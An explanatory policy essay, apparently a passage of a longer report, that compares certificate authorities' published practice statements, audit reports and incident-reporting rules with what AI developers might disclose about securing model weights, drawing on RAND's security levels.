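# Certificate authorities' public practice statements and incident reports as a model for what AI developers disclose about weight security

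## What are certificate authorities and model weights, and what do they have in common?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs digital certificates, the files a web browser uses to check that it has reached the site whose address the user typed. CAs sign with cryptographic keys, and the security of ordinary web traffic depends on those keys staying secret. Browser makers therefore trust a CA only if it meets certain conditions, which include publishing an account of how it works and reporting its failures publicly. The weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers it runs on, are also a secret whose loss could harm people outside the company that holds them. Whether the rules for CAs could serve as a pattern for what AI developers disclose depends first on how each secret works.

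### One HTTPS connection

When a customer opens her bank's website, her request crosses networks that neither she nor the bank controls, and whoever runs one of them, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could answer in the bank's place. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, guards against this with pairs of matched keys. The bank's server keeps a private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks, so that they can verify signatures the bank made with the private key.

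An impostor can make a key pair too, so the browser needs someone to vouch that a given public key belongs to the bank. A certificate does this job. Chokhani, Ford and colleagues (2003), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework*, a reference document that the industry cites as RFC 3647, describe a certificate as binding a public key to information that identifies the holder of the matching private key. The customer, who acts on that binding, is a "relying party" in their vocabulary. The check runs roughly as follows:

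1. The server sends its certificate, which contains the bank's web address, the bank's public key and a CA's signature over both.
2. The browser confirms that the address matches and that the certificate has not expired.
3. The browser verifies the CA's signature and follows it upwards. The CA's everyday signing key has a certificate of its own, which the CA signed with a more closely guarded root key. The browser looks for the matching root certificate in a list that came with the software.
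4. The server signs some data unique to this connection, which proves that it holds the private key that goes with the certificate.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) explains that the customer may see a warning or an error page if the trail in step 3 does not end at a root on the list. If it does, she sees no such message. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, writes in its Root Store Policy that the software relies on the listed CAs "without having to ask users for further permission or information".

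A CA is supposed to sign a certificate only after checking that the applicant controls the web address in it, but the signature doesn't show whether the CA did this check. A thief who copies a CA's private key, or a rogue employee who can use it, could therefore sign a certificate pairing the bank's address with his own public key. If he can also intercept traffic between the customer and the bank, her browser will run the four steps, detect no problem, and open an encrypted connection to him.

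In general, any CA on the browser's list can sign for any address, so the thief does not need the key of the CA that the bank uses. The stolen key may belong to a company in a different country that neither the bank nor the customer has heard of. CAs can reduce this risk by limiting a signing certificate to particular addresses, which Mozilla encourages but does not always require. The harm from one poorly protected key therefore falls mostly on people who did not choose the CA and had no way to judge it.

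### Root stores, root programs and the common rules

Google calls the list of certificate authorities a browser trusts a root store, and the team and rules that govern it a root program. Chrome used to use the root store of whatever operating system it ran on, but Google now keeps its own. Mozilla's root store is used well beyond Firefox because Mozilla publishes it as part of a free software library that other companies build into their products.

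A root program's main sanction is removing a CA's root certificate. Google reserves the right to do this, or to limit which of the CA's certificates Chrome accepts, if the CA fails to meet its policy. To keep down the number of dangerous keys, Chrome will generally carry at most two root certificates per CA owner from 15 September 2027, and Google is phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Google says a root must bring Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it.

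The minimum rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software makers. Its Baseline Requirements, in effect since July 2012, cover how a CA verifies applicants, protects its keys, and issues and revokes certificates. The Forum amends them by ballot and published its latest change on 7 September 2026. According to the opening paragraph of the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules bind no CA until software makers adopt and enforce them. Mozilla and Google adopt and enforce them, and both add stricter rules.

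The Forum limits how long a website's certificate may last. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026, and it falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a single bad certificate but do much less against a stolen CA key, because the thief can keep signing new certificates until browser makers stop accepting that key.

Mozilla also requires an audit before it admits a CA and at least once a year after that. An independent, qualified auditor must use either the WebTrust criteria or those of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The audit must cover how the CA's controls operated over a whole period, not just on a single day. Audit periods must run without gaps from when the CA generates the key until Mozilla no longer trusts it.

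### Certificate policies and certification practice statements

RFC 3647 (Chokhani et al.) defines terms for the documents that CAs publish. It adopts an older definition of a certificate policy (CP) as a named set of rules that indicates whom a certificate is meant for, or which kinds of use it is secure enough to support. It defines a certification practice statement (CPS) as a statement of the practices a CA follows in issuing, managing, revoking and renewing certificates.

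A CP sets out what participants must do and usually covers many organisations. A CPS explains in more detail how a single CA meets those requirements. The RFC illustrates CPs with two imaginary policies for the airline industry. Under the general-purpose policy, any employee in the company directory could get a certificate automatically and keep the key in ordinary software. Under the commercial-grade policy, for payments and contracts, the key would have to be kept in an approved hardware token, and the airline could require the employee to collect the token in person and show a badge. An airline running its own CA under the stricter policy would write a CPS explaining which tokens it issues, who checks the badge, and what happens when somebody loses a token.

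The Baseline Requirements are themselves a CP, and each CA's CPS describes how it meets them. Many CAs combine their CP and CPS into one document, a CP/CPS, and people in the industry often use the names loosely. While preparing the 2022 edition of the Root Store Policy, Ben Wilson of Mozilla argued that Mozilla should rely on the CPS in particular, because a CA is more likely to describe there how it meets a requirement. The current edition, version 3.1, in force since 1 July 2026, requires every CA to publish a CPS or a combined CP/CPS with enough information for Mozilla, auditors and relying parties to assess its practices.

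An AI developer that borrowed this model but published only a policy would tell outsiders which standard it accepts. If it also published a practice statement, it would be making claims about its own operations that an auditor or a former employee could show to be false.

### Model weights

An AI model like those behind current chatbots consists of an architecture, which is the structure of the computation, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. Most later work on securing weights takes its terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a US policy research organisation.

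RAND's case for guarding weights rests on the gap between the cost of training a leading model and the cost of running it. Training takes scarce data, expertise and computing power, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model already cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. He also avoids any monitoring and restrictions the developer applies to paying customers.

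The commercial motive for secrecy is therefore strong. RAND adds a public motive, since future models may have capabilities that matter for national security, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

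Some developers publish their models' weights. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that this lets users run a model without sharing their data with its developer, but also makes use and misuse harder to monitor. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that are already public, so the question of who can access them arises only when a developer intends to keep them private.

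Weights resemble a signing key in that both are a definite thing to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can be leaked in a short conversation. Weights are a digital artifact that runs to terabytes for a leading model. RAND also observes that most people and programs that use a model need only its outputs, not free access to read its weights. A developer can therefore put a narrow, copy-resistant interface between users and the weights. CAs do something similar with hardware security modules, which sign with a key without releasing it, and RAND recommends developing comparable devices for AI.

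"Weight access" covers any person, program or supplier able to read, copy or change the weights, not just employees with passwords.

### The RAND security levels

Protection is a matter of degree, and RAND grades it by the attacker that a system can likely withstand.

| Level | Attacks the system should thwart | Who might mount them, in RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
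| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, at a rate of more than 100 operations a year |
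| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military takeover. They and the experts estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. The researchers generally placed a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

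The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed a good deal about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens; others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. An SL label, particularly a high one, therefore reflects a judgement on which specialists differ. RAND itself describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

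RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching SL3. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a standard for the top level, which they describe as security that could plausibly thwart institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but by August 2026 it had concluded in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* that proven technology is enough to build SL5 sites for running models that have finished training.

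### The shared problem

CAs and AI developers are similar in that a fairly small number of organisations each hold a secret, and its misuse may harm people who never dealt with the organisation. This description fits CAs better, because a stolen key is dangerous by its nature, while the danger from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. After a theft, browser makers can stop accepting a key, but nobody can recall copied weights.

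Outsiders cannot inspect how a certificate authority (CA) protects its signing keys or how an AI developer protects its model weights. A relying party's trust in a certificate depends, according to Chokhani and colleagues, on the CA's practices, procedures and security controls, none of which are visible in the browser. People who worry about model theft have at least as little information. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker introduced the RAND levels, remarked that where the developers stand "is of course not publicly stated anywhere", and then gave a personal estimate. This is one specialist's impression, but it shows that an informed outsider had to estimate.

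RAND's 2024 report aims to give developers, policymakers and others a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security, but it accepts that companies cannot responsibly share a good deal of what they know about their defences. RFC 3647 addressed the same difficulty two decades earlier. It allowed a CA to keep its full practice statement private and publish only a summary, leaving out provisions that might give an attacker useful information about its operations. Browser makers have since pressed for much more than a summary. AI developers now face the question CAs have been working through, which is what an organisation can say publicly about its security without weakening it.

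## What does a certification practice statement disclose, and what may it withhold?

CAs in Mozilla's root store all use the same table of contents for their practice statements. It comes from RFC 3647, a guide by Chokhani and colleagues to writing such documents. Mozilla has required it since April 2020, according to the *Root Store Policy Archive*. A reader who wants to know how many people it takes to use a CA's signing key can compare the answers under the same numbered heading in each CA's document.

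### The common outline

The outline has nine parts. Parts 1 to 4 introduce the CA, state where it publishes its documents, explain how it checks applicants, and follow a certificate from application to revocation. Part 7 gives the technical format of certificates and of the lists in which a CA announces revocations. Parts 8 and 9 cover audits and legal matters. Most of what a CA publishes about protecting its keys sits in parts 5 and 6, under these main headings:

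| Heading | Topics beneath it |
|---|---|
| 5.1 Physical controls | Location of sites, entry, power, water, fire, storage media, waste, off-site backup |
| 5.2 Procedural controls | Trusted roles, number of people per task, proof of identity for each role, duties that one person may not combine |
| 5.3 Personnel controls | Qualifications, background checks, training, job rotation, sanctions, contractors |
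| 5.4 Audit logging | Events that go into the log, frequency of review, retention period, protection of the log |
| 5.7 Compromise and disaster recovery | Incident handling, compromise of a CA's key, continuity after a disaster |
| 6.1 Key pair generation | Who or what creates keys, key sizes, permitted uses |
| 6.2 Private key protection | Hardware standards, control by several people, escrow, backup, transfer between devices, activation, destruction |
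| 6.5 to 6.7 | Security of computers, software development and networks |

Mozilla forbids CAs to drop any of the headings or leave a section blank. A CA with nothing to state must write "No Stipulation", and it may use those words only if the document imposes no requirement on the subject. These rules make gaps visible. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt, for example, writes "No stipulation" under job rotation and under how often it processes its audit logs. It says under another heading that its staff monitor the logs, but it makes no public promise about how often.

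### What Let's Encrypt publishes

Let's Encrypt, a CA run by the US non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), automatically issues certificates to anyone who can show control of a web address. The details below come from version 6.1 of ISRG's published CP/CPS, a combined document dated 12 May 2026 (ISRG, 2026).

ISRG writes that people may materially affect the operation of its certificate systems only while serving in a "trusted role". It describes three such roles. Administrators design, build and run the infrastructure. Software engineers also design and build it, but with less access. Managers have authority over decisions about operations. People must pass a background check before taking up a role, covering at least their criminal record and employment history, and must repeat their training each year. Contractors follow the same rules. If ISRG learns that someone has broken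 its policies, it removes that person from trusted roles until it has reviewed what happened.

Some tasks, such as generating a key or entering a room that houses the running systems, require at least two people in trusted roles to be present. For access to the private keys themselves, ISRG says only that "multiple people" are required, both physically and logically, and that this rule covers every copy of a key, including backups. The RFC's heading for this passage refers to "n out of m" control, in which any n members of a group of m must act together, but ISRG gives neither number.

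Software processes ordinary certificates without a person approving each one. It confirms that the applicant controls the address, checks the draft certificate for errors and passes it to a hardware security module for signing. Only signing with a root key requires direct action by a person. A dishonest engineer might therefore gain more by tampering with the software than by trying to copy a key. To guard against this, ISRG doesn't let anyone who can deploy software to the certificate systems also commit code to the core CA software unilaterally. Any change to the systems also needs a review by someone other than the person who requested it.

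ISRG keeps its keys in hardware modules that meet level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-2 or FIPS 140-3, the US government's standards for them. The modules generate the keys and transfer them only to other modules, in encrypted form, for redundancy or backup. ISRG states that the keys never exist in readable form outside the modules and that it stores the root keys offline. When a new module arrives, staff confirm the serial number of its tamper-evident bag with the vendor.

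ISRG protects backup keys under the same rules as the originals, on devices that meet the same standard and always under the control of more than one person. It keeps the backups in several places, on site and off site. It operates at least two secure facilities, either of which could run the CA without the other. All facilities and copies of the keys are in the United States.

ISRG lists what each log entry must contain (the time, the person or machine that made it, and a description) and requires a witness for handwritten entries. It commits to keeping logs for at least the period in section 5.4.3 of the Baseline Requirements but doesn't state that period, so the reader has to look it up there.

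ISRG withholds details that might help a thief, including how many people hold each role, who they are, how many of them it takes to unlock a key, how many backups exist, where in the United States the facilities are, and which company makes the hardware modules. Readers still learn the main features of the protection, and several of the claims are specific enough to be proven false. For example, ISRG would have violated its statement if an auditor found a key on an ordinary server or one administrator alone with a backup device.

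ISRG's commitments vary in precision. It promises to fix critical vulnerabilities within 96 hours, high-risk ones within a month, medium-risk ones within three months and low-risk ones within six. It also says it applies security updates "in a timely fashion" and secures system access with multi-factor authentication "whenever possible". If it cannot establish with a high degree of certainty that a suspect CA key is safe, it will revoke the certificates that rely on the key and notify root programs and customers. Its security officers decide the order of these steps, and it sets no deadline for the notifications.

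### Mozilla's test for a practice statement

Mozilla decided in 2026 that too many certification practice statements disclosed too little. In *MRSP 3.1*, a thread on Mozilla's public policy forum, Wilson (2026) explained that CAs increasingly cited the Baseline Requirements, which made it harder to see what each CA actually did. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), which announced version 3.1 of the Root Store Policy, describes wide variation in quality, with some CAs giving extensive detail and others only high-level descriptions.

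Under the revised section 3.3, a "technically competent reviewer" must be able to determine the CA's implementation commitments from the public document, understand which certificates the practices apply to, and assess whether the practices meet the rules. Mozilla's *CP/CPS Documentation Guidance* defines an implementation commitment as a statement of how the CA carries out a requirement or performs an activity. Mozilla does not define the reviewer's competence, but its *CP/CPS Documentation Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a CA ask itself whether the reviewer could understand its operations without contacting the CA. It lists researchers, relying parties, software developers and auditors among the intended readers.

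Commitments must also be explicit, bounded and verifiable. Mozilla defines an explicit statement as one that makes clear what the CA does, and a bounded statement as one that gives limits, thresholds or constraints where they apply. A statement is verifiable if an independent person can evaluate it by reading documents, auditing, or examining other objective evidence. The table paraphrases the guidance's paired examples of weak and strong sentences for each requirement.

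| Demand | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The CA "may perform additional verification" | Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, the CA checks the applicant's legal, physical and operational existence, its right to the web address, and the authority of the person asking |
| Bounded | The CA keeps audit logs for "an appropriate period" | The CA keeps logs from its issuance systems for at least seven years |
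| Bounded | The CA reviews access rights "periodically" | The CA reviews access rights to its issuance systems at least every quarter |
| Verifiable | The CA has "strong security controls" | Everyone with administrative access to the issuance systems must use multi-factor authentication |

Mozilla does not let a CA use vague words such as "promptly" or "as appropriate" in place of a figure it could reasonably give, but allows them where no figure would make sense.

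The public can check only some of the verifiable claims in a practice statement. Anyone can compare a certificate with the format its CA has published, because certificates are public. But outsiders cannot tell whether a CA reviews its access rights every quarter, so only an auditor who can see the records can verify its strong claims about access.

Section 3.3.3 applies these demands to practices that materially affect how certificates are issued, validated and revoked, and how their status is reported. Key protection is not on that list, though a stolen key would undermine everything on it. It falls under the more general duty in section 3.3.1 to describe implementation commitments, and the guidance lists key management among the things reviewers would generally expect to find. Mozilla's disclosure rules are therefore less specific about key protection, the part of the CA regime most relevant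 to weight security. Mozilla's examples about access rights and multi-factor authentication suggest that it wants the same standard of writing for key protection too.

### Citing the Baseline Requirements is not enough

A CA may refer to outside standards for definitions and rules, and Mozilla encourages this because copied text goes out of date. The CA must still describe its own practice. A bare statement that it complies with the Baseline Requirements is one of Mozilla's standard examples of poor drafting.

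A CA can keep its internal procedures confidential and mention that they exist, but a reviewer should be able to find out how it meets a requirement without seeing them. In one of Mozilla's paired examples, the weak sentence says the CA validates according to "internal procedures", while the strong one cites a named, numbered and publicly available document.

ISRG's treatment of log retention is a borderline case. One of Mozilla's good examples is a CA that handles revocation requests within the timelines of a particular section of the Baseline Requirements, and ISRG does much the same for its logs. But Mozilla's good example for logs gives a number of years. ISRG has until 1 July 2027 to add one, because CAs need not comply with sections 3.3.1 to 3.3.6 before then. The reviewer test has applied since version 3.1 took effect in July 2026, along with a shorter requirement that documents be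 explicit, bounded and auditable.

The date came out of the public discussion. On 12 May 2026, Trevoli Ponds-White, writing from an Amazon address, suggested that CAs would need more time to edit their documents, and Wilson set a deadline of 15 October 2026. Martijn Katerbarg then asked him to match the July 2027 date that Apple had proposed for its own changes. He wrote that several CAs still had to convert and split their documents, and that mistakes made in a rush could have a large impact. Wilson agreed a quarter of an hour later.

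None of the five people who replied to Wilson in the thread objected that fuller descriptions would help an attacker. They asked for time and for clarity about where to publish and which outside documents they could cite. Aaron Gable wrote that the changes to content did not seem onerous. This is only modest evidence that CAs can accept the new standard, because few people took part and the adopted text lets a CA withhold sensitive details.

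### Annual review and public history

A CA must review its CP/CPS at least once every 365 days and update it where necessary. It must raise the version number and add a dated entry to the change log even if nothing else has changed. Mozilla offers a model entry stating that the annual review was completed with no substantive changes.

By July 2027 each CA must also publish the document in a structured text format, such as Markdown, in a public repository that preserves earlier versions and their dates. Reviewers can then compare versions line by line without the CA's help. CAs may still draft in Microsoft Word and need not convert their old PDFs. They must keep old versions available, going back to the creation of the root certificate, for as long as Mozilla trusts any part of the hierarchy that operated under those versions, even if the CA changes hands. For roots that Mozilla accepted before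 the end of 2022, CAs need only keep the versions that are still reasonably available. The documents' licence must allow Mozilla to reuse them. If the CA names no licence, Mozilla treats its application for inclusion as permission for the public to reuse them too.

ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, drafts its combined certificate policy and certification practice statement (CP/CPS) in a public GitHub repository, and a revision becomes official once it appears on the Let's Encrypt website. Let's Encrypt's *Policy and Legal Repository* lists earlier versions back to 5 May 2015. The document's revision table shows that ISRG updated its trusted roles in January 2025 and its text on hardware validation standards in July 2025. Someone who suspected that ISRG had loosened its protection of keys could compare the versions from before and after those dates.

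A public history is useful only if the text is accurate. Mozilla requires the CP/CPS to reflect the CA's current practices accurately, and requires the CA to follow it at all times. A CA that departs from its own document must report an incident, even if it broke no other rule. Mozilla's guidance asks only that CAs update the document within "a reasonable period" after a change in practice, although it tells CAs to avoid phrases of that kind. A careful CA will revise the text before changing its practices, because otherwise its operations would contradict the document until the update.

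Omitting a required statement can also be a lapse. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required each CA to state in its policy document that it adheres to Chrome's root program policy. ISRG missed the deadline. A staff member posting as aaron (2026) disclosed this in August in *Let's Encrypt*, a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, and ISRG published version 6.2 with the missing statement on 13 August.

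### What a CA may keep back

Mozilla no longer accepts the bare summary that RFC 3647 allowed. The public document must be good enough for a competent reviewer, but section 3.3.1 lets a CA withhold information that "would reasonably be expected to materially increase risk" to the security of its systems or facilities. Enough must remain for the reviewer to understand the CA's commitments and judge whether it conforms to the rules.

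The wording sets a fairly high bar for secrecy. Almost any fact about an organisation might help some attacker a little, but a CA can use the exemption only if it reasonably expects disclosure to materially increase risk. Even then, it can leave out the sensitive detail but must still state the commitment behind it. The CA makes this judgement first, but Mozilla reviews the whole document and could find that it discloses too little.

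Mozilla lists examples of what CAs generally should not publish:

- private keys, internal passwords, authentication secrets and other private cryptographic material
- detailed network security configurations and internal IP addressing schemes
- details of vulnerabilities that would make a compromise easier, and detailed exploit paths
- details of physical security that would help someone get in without permission
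- sensitive procedures for responding to incidents

The list ends with a general entry for anything else that would materially weaken security. The list comes from guidance, which explains the policy without adding to it, so it does not bind CAs as section 3.3.1 does.

Under this proviso, for example, the same guidance does not require a CA to publish a detailed diagram of the network on which it issues certificates. But a reviewer should still be able to tell from the CP/CPS that access is controlled, that staff must use multi-factor authentication where it applies, that the systems log privileged actions, and that monitoring is in place. Similarly, under Mozilla's answers to common questions, a CA may describe its general incident response commitments and withhold escalation routes and internal contact details. Mozilla also does not want an inventory of software, products and vendors, unless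 a reviewer could not understand the CA's practices without it.

Some of ISRG's omissions are easier to defend under this list than others. The location of a key facility is plausibly a physical detail that would help an intruder, and Mozilla does not normally expect CAs to name the maker of a hardware module. Omitting the number of people who must act together to use a key is harder to justify, because that number is not among Mozilla's examples and RFC 3647 has a heading under which a CA could disclose it. A thief who learned that he had to corrupt three people out of seven would know more about what the theft required, but a reviewer would also know much more about how difficult it would be. Mozilla's guidance does not settle the question, and a CA could argue it either way.

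### Detailed controls reports

Some details of a CA's security are too sensitive to publish but too important for its overseers to ignore. An ordinary public audit report does not provide them. It gives the auditor's opinion that the CA met the criteria but includes little about which controls the auditor examined or how. Wilson (2026), in another *MRSP 3.1* thread, described the gap between high-level audit opinions and the underlying controls as one reason for new audit rules.

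Version 3.1 therefore introduces the detailed controls report, which an external auditor writes mainly for the CA's management and which Mozilla can ask to see. Only CAs that Mozilla trusts for websites need one, and it comes on top of the existing audits. The policy sets minimum contents:

- a description of the CA's system, including its boundaries and its dealings with customers and third parties
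- the rules that apply, chiefly the Baseline Requirements and the CA/Browser Forum's network security requirements, with a map from each rule to the controls that serve it
- a description of the controls
- the auditor's tests of the controls, with their nature, timing, extent and results
- an evaluation of whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout the audit period
- the sources of evidence
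- the scope of the testing, with any limits or exclusions

Suppose a CA requires two people to open the safe that holds a backup key. Under Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance*, a detailed controls report should explain what risk the rule addresses, whether people or machines enforce it, who is responsible for it and what record each opening leaves. It should also explain how the auditor tested the rule, perhaps by watching an opening or comparing a sample of the safe's log entries with staff rosters, and what the test found. The report can also mention weaknesses too small to affect the auditor's formal opinion, which might not appear in the public audit. The CA/Browser Forum's *Sample detailed report* illustrates the form with an invented company, ABC Certification Authority, which describes its own system in a section on scope, boundaries and services.

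CAs submit these reports only on request. Mozilla's policy requires a CA to state each year that it has the report and to be able to provide the latest one within 30 days of a request. The CA may not sign an agreement with its auditor that would prevent this, and if such an agreement blocks a request, Mozilla may treat the CA as having failed its audit requirements. Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions* adds that Mozilla will normally take its questions to the CA and that the auditor owes Mozilla no separate duties.

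The CA may redact the report it gives Mozilla, but only where disclosure would materially increase the risk to its systems. Redactions must be narrow and clearly marked, and must let Mozilla evaluate the report's scope, testing, findings and conclusions. Mozilla agrees to limit the report to staff who need it and not to pass it on, except as the law requires or "as reasonably necessary to enforce this policy". That last exception could presumably apply if Mozilla had to publicly justify removing a CA.

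It is hard to say how much scrutiny this will bring. Mozilla said in its announcement that it expects to read the reports only as needed, for example when it investigates an incident or considers a new root, so many may never reach an overseer. The CA's managers will still have them, and Mozilla hopes this will lead them to notice weaknesses earlier and pay for repairs.

The requirement has not yet been tried in practice, since it applies to annual audit periods that begin on or after 1 July 2027. The earliest of these periods ends in June 2028, so the first compulsory reports will probably appear in the second half of that year. Some auditors who work to the European criteria already write similar reports, and Mozilla will accept those if they include everything on its list.

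### Three tiers of disclosure

Anyone can read a CA's CP/CPS, and Mozilla can obtain the detailed controls report in confidence. Some details of the CA's security ordinarily appear in neither document. The table shows how this division applies to five subjects, with examples from Mozilla's guidance and ISRG's CP/CPS.

| Subject | Public | Overseer only, on request | Never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
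| Signing keys | Standard of the hardware modules; need for several people to act together | How the auditor tested the controls, and the results | The keys |
| Staff access | Trusted roles; multi-factor authentication; how often the CA reviews access | Who is responsible for each control, how often it operates, what evidence it leaves | Passwords and other login secrets |
| Network | Existence of access controls, logging and monitoring | Major systems, how they interact, where controls operate | IP addresses, firewall rules, switch settings |
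| Buildings | Country, number of sites, constant monitoring (ISRG) | Facilities within the audit's scope, where relevant | Details that would materially help an intruder |
| Weaknesses | Deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities (ISRG) | Control failures, and management's plans to correct them | Exploit paths, penetration test reports |

The CA makes a public commitment on every subject in the table, but withholds more as the level of detail increases. An organisation that said nothing about access to its most valuable secret because security is sensitive would not meet Mozilla's standard for a CA.

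The column heading "Never disclosed" needs some qualification. Mozilla says that controls reports "ordinarily" should not include the items in that column, which leaves room for exceptions, and auditors who inspect systems and re-run controls will see things they do not write down. Besides passwords and keys, the column includes reports of penetration tests, in which a CA hires people to try to break in. Mozilla's guidance would ordinarily keep source code out of the controls reports too. An overseer might well want to read the test reports and the code, but Mozilla accepts the auditor's account of how the controls performed, which avoids putting a list of a CA's weak points into another organisation's files.

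## What must a certificate authority report when something goes wrong?

A CA that departs from its own practice statement must normally report the lapse publicly within 72 hours of noticing it. If an intruder gets into the CA's systems, or the CA finds a serious weakness in them, it must tell Mozilla confidentially within 24 hours. Both duties can apply to the same event.

### What counts as an incident

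The rules for public reports are in the *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) of the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several root programs run jointly to keep records on CAs. Version 3.2 of the guidelines has been in effect since 20 March 2026. Mozilla requires the CAs in its root store to follow them.

At a minimum, CCADB counts as an incident any failure by a CA to meet its own published policies, the CA/Browser Forum's requirements, CCADB's policy or the policy of a root program. The failure need not cause any harm. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* gives examples including faulty certificates, late revocations, misconfigured revocation lists and failures to communicate properly. Mozilla accepts that opinions will differ on how serious an incident is, but it expects a response of similar speed and quality in every case, because even a small incident lets a CA confirm that its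 response process works.

Most of the incidents CAs report do not involve a stolen key. In an October 2023 briefing, Wilson (2023), in *Browser News*, counted about 95 incidents on Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, since the start of that year. In the largest group, 23 incidents, certificates that name an organisation contained errors or broke a rule. Another 17 were failures in the services that tell browsers whether a CA has revoked a certificate, and 12 were failures to disclose something. None of the eleven named categories covered break-ins or stolen keys.

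### The deadlines

Suppose a CA promises in its CPS to review access rights to its issuance systems every quarter, and at noon on 1 March an engineer notices that nobody did the last review. No certificate is wrong and no key has leaked, but the CA has broken its own published commitment and must file a report. These deadlines then apply:

| Event | Deadline | What the CA must do |
|---|---|---|
| The CA learns of an incident, or of an audit finding it has not yet reported | 72 hours | Post a preliminary or full report, or reply to one that an outsider has posted |
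| First disclosure | 14 days | Post the full report |
| Someone asks a question or comments | 7 days | Reply, if only to acknowledge it and say when an answer will follow |
| A planned repair changes, finishes or slips | 3 days | Post an update |
| No date agreed for the next update | 7 days | Post an update |

The CA in the example has until noon on 4 March to file its first report. If it files then, the full report is due on 18 March.

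A preliminary report can be very short. Its template has three entries: what happened, which rules the CA broke and who found the problem. But the CA's first filing must also accurately state the impact as then known and whether the CA has contained the problem. If the CA later finds that it understated the impact, it must publish a correction saying when it noticed the error, how it happened and how the CA will avoid another. This should make a CA careful about early reassurance. CCADB also tells CAs to avoid claims that nobody can corroborate, and gives the example of a claim that an issue has no security impact.

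The 72 hours begin when the CA becomes aware of a lapse, so they may never begin if the CA doesn't look for them. An outsider's report can start the 72 hours instead, since CCADB encourages anyone with credible, well-substantiated evidence to file one.

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA must also revoke faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, and Mozilla grants no exceptions. A CA that expects to miss the deadline must immediately file a separate preliminary report. It must then post, at least weekly, how many certificates it has revoked and how many remain.

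### The template, field by field

A full report has eight parts. The CA must complete every field that applies and mark the others "N/A". The last column shows how the CA in the example might fill in each part.

| Part | What the CA must supply | The skipped access review |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | CA's database number; short description; when the lapse began, when the CA noticed and when it ended; the policy sections it broke; whether the CA, an outsider or an auditor found it | The CPS section that promises quarterly reviews; "Self Reported" |
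| Impact | Number and type of certificates affected and how many are still valid; a way for outsiders to identify them all; whether the CA stopped issuing, and why or why not | No certificates affected; number of accounts that went without review |
| Timeline | Events before, during and after the incident, preferably to the minute, including earlier changes that contributed | Date when the person who ran the reviews changed jobs |
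| Related incidents | Similar cases from at least the past two years, at any CA | Other CAs' missed reviews |
| Root cause analysis | For each contributing factor: what it was, when it arose, how it escaped notice and how it interacted with the others | No deputy for the task; no alert for an overdue review |
| Lessons learned | What went well, what didn't, and where the CA got lucky | Two former staff still had accounts, but the logs show no use |
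| Action items | Each repair, with its kind, the cause it addresses, evaluation criteria, due date and status | Software that suspends accounts nobody has reviewed |
| Appendix | Supporting data, including a list of affected certificates | Redacted extract from the review log |

CCADB asks for a root cause analysis that goes past the first explanation. One method it recommends, the "5 Whys", is to ask why repeatedly until the underlying cause appears. If the CA in the example reported that an employee forgot, it would also have to explain why a public commitment depended on one person's memory and why nobody noticed for weeks. CCADB also asks for the analysis to be blameless, meaning that it looks for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to punish.

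The "Where we got lucky" field is for things that turned out well but that the CA can't rely on next time, such as an outside researcher finding the flaw before a criminal did. It records danger that the impact figures don't show. In the example, no harm occurred, but two former employees could have used their accounts. CCADB says items in this field should generally lead to an action item, and items under "What didn't go well" must have at least one.

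CCADB requires action items that add protection against future incidents, beyond stopping the current problem. The CA labels each item as preventing, mitigating or detecting a recurrence. It must also say how it will measure whether the repair worked, preferably with evidence the public can check, such as Certificate Transparency logs (public records of the certificates CAs have issued). Where no such evidence exists, as with the skipped review, CCADB allows a qualitative assessment.

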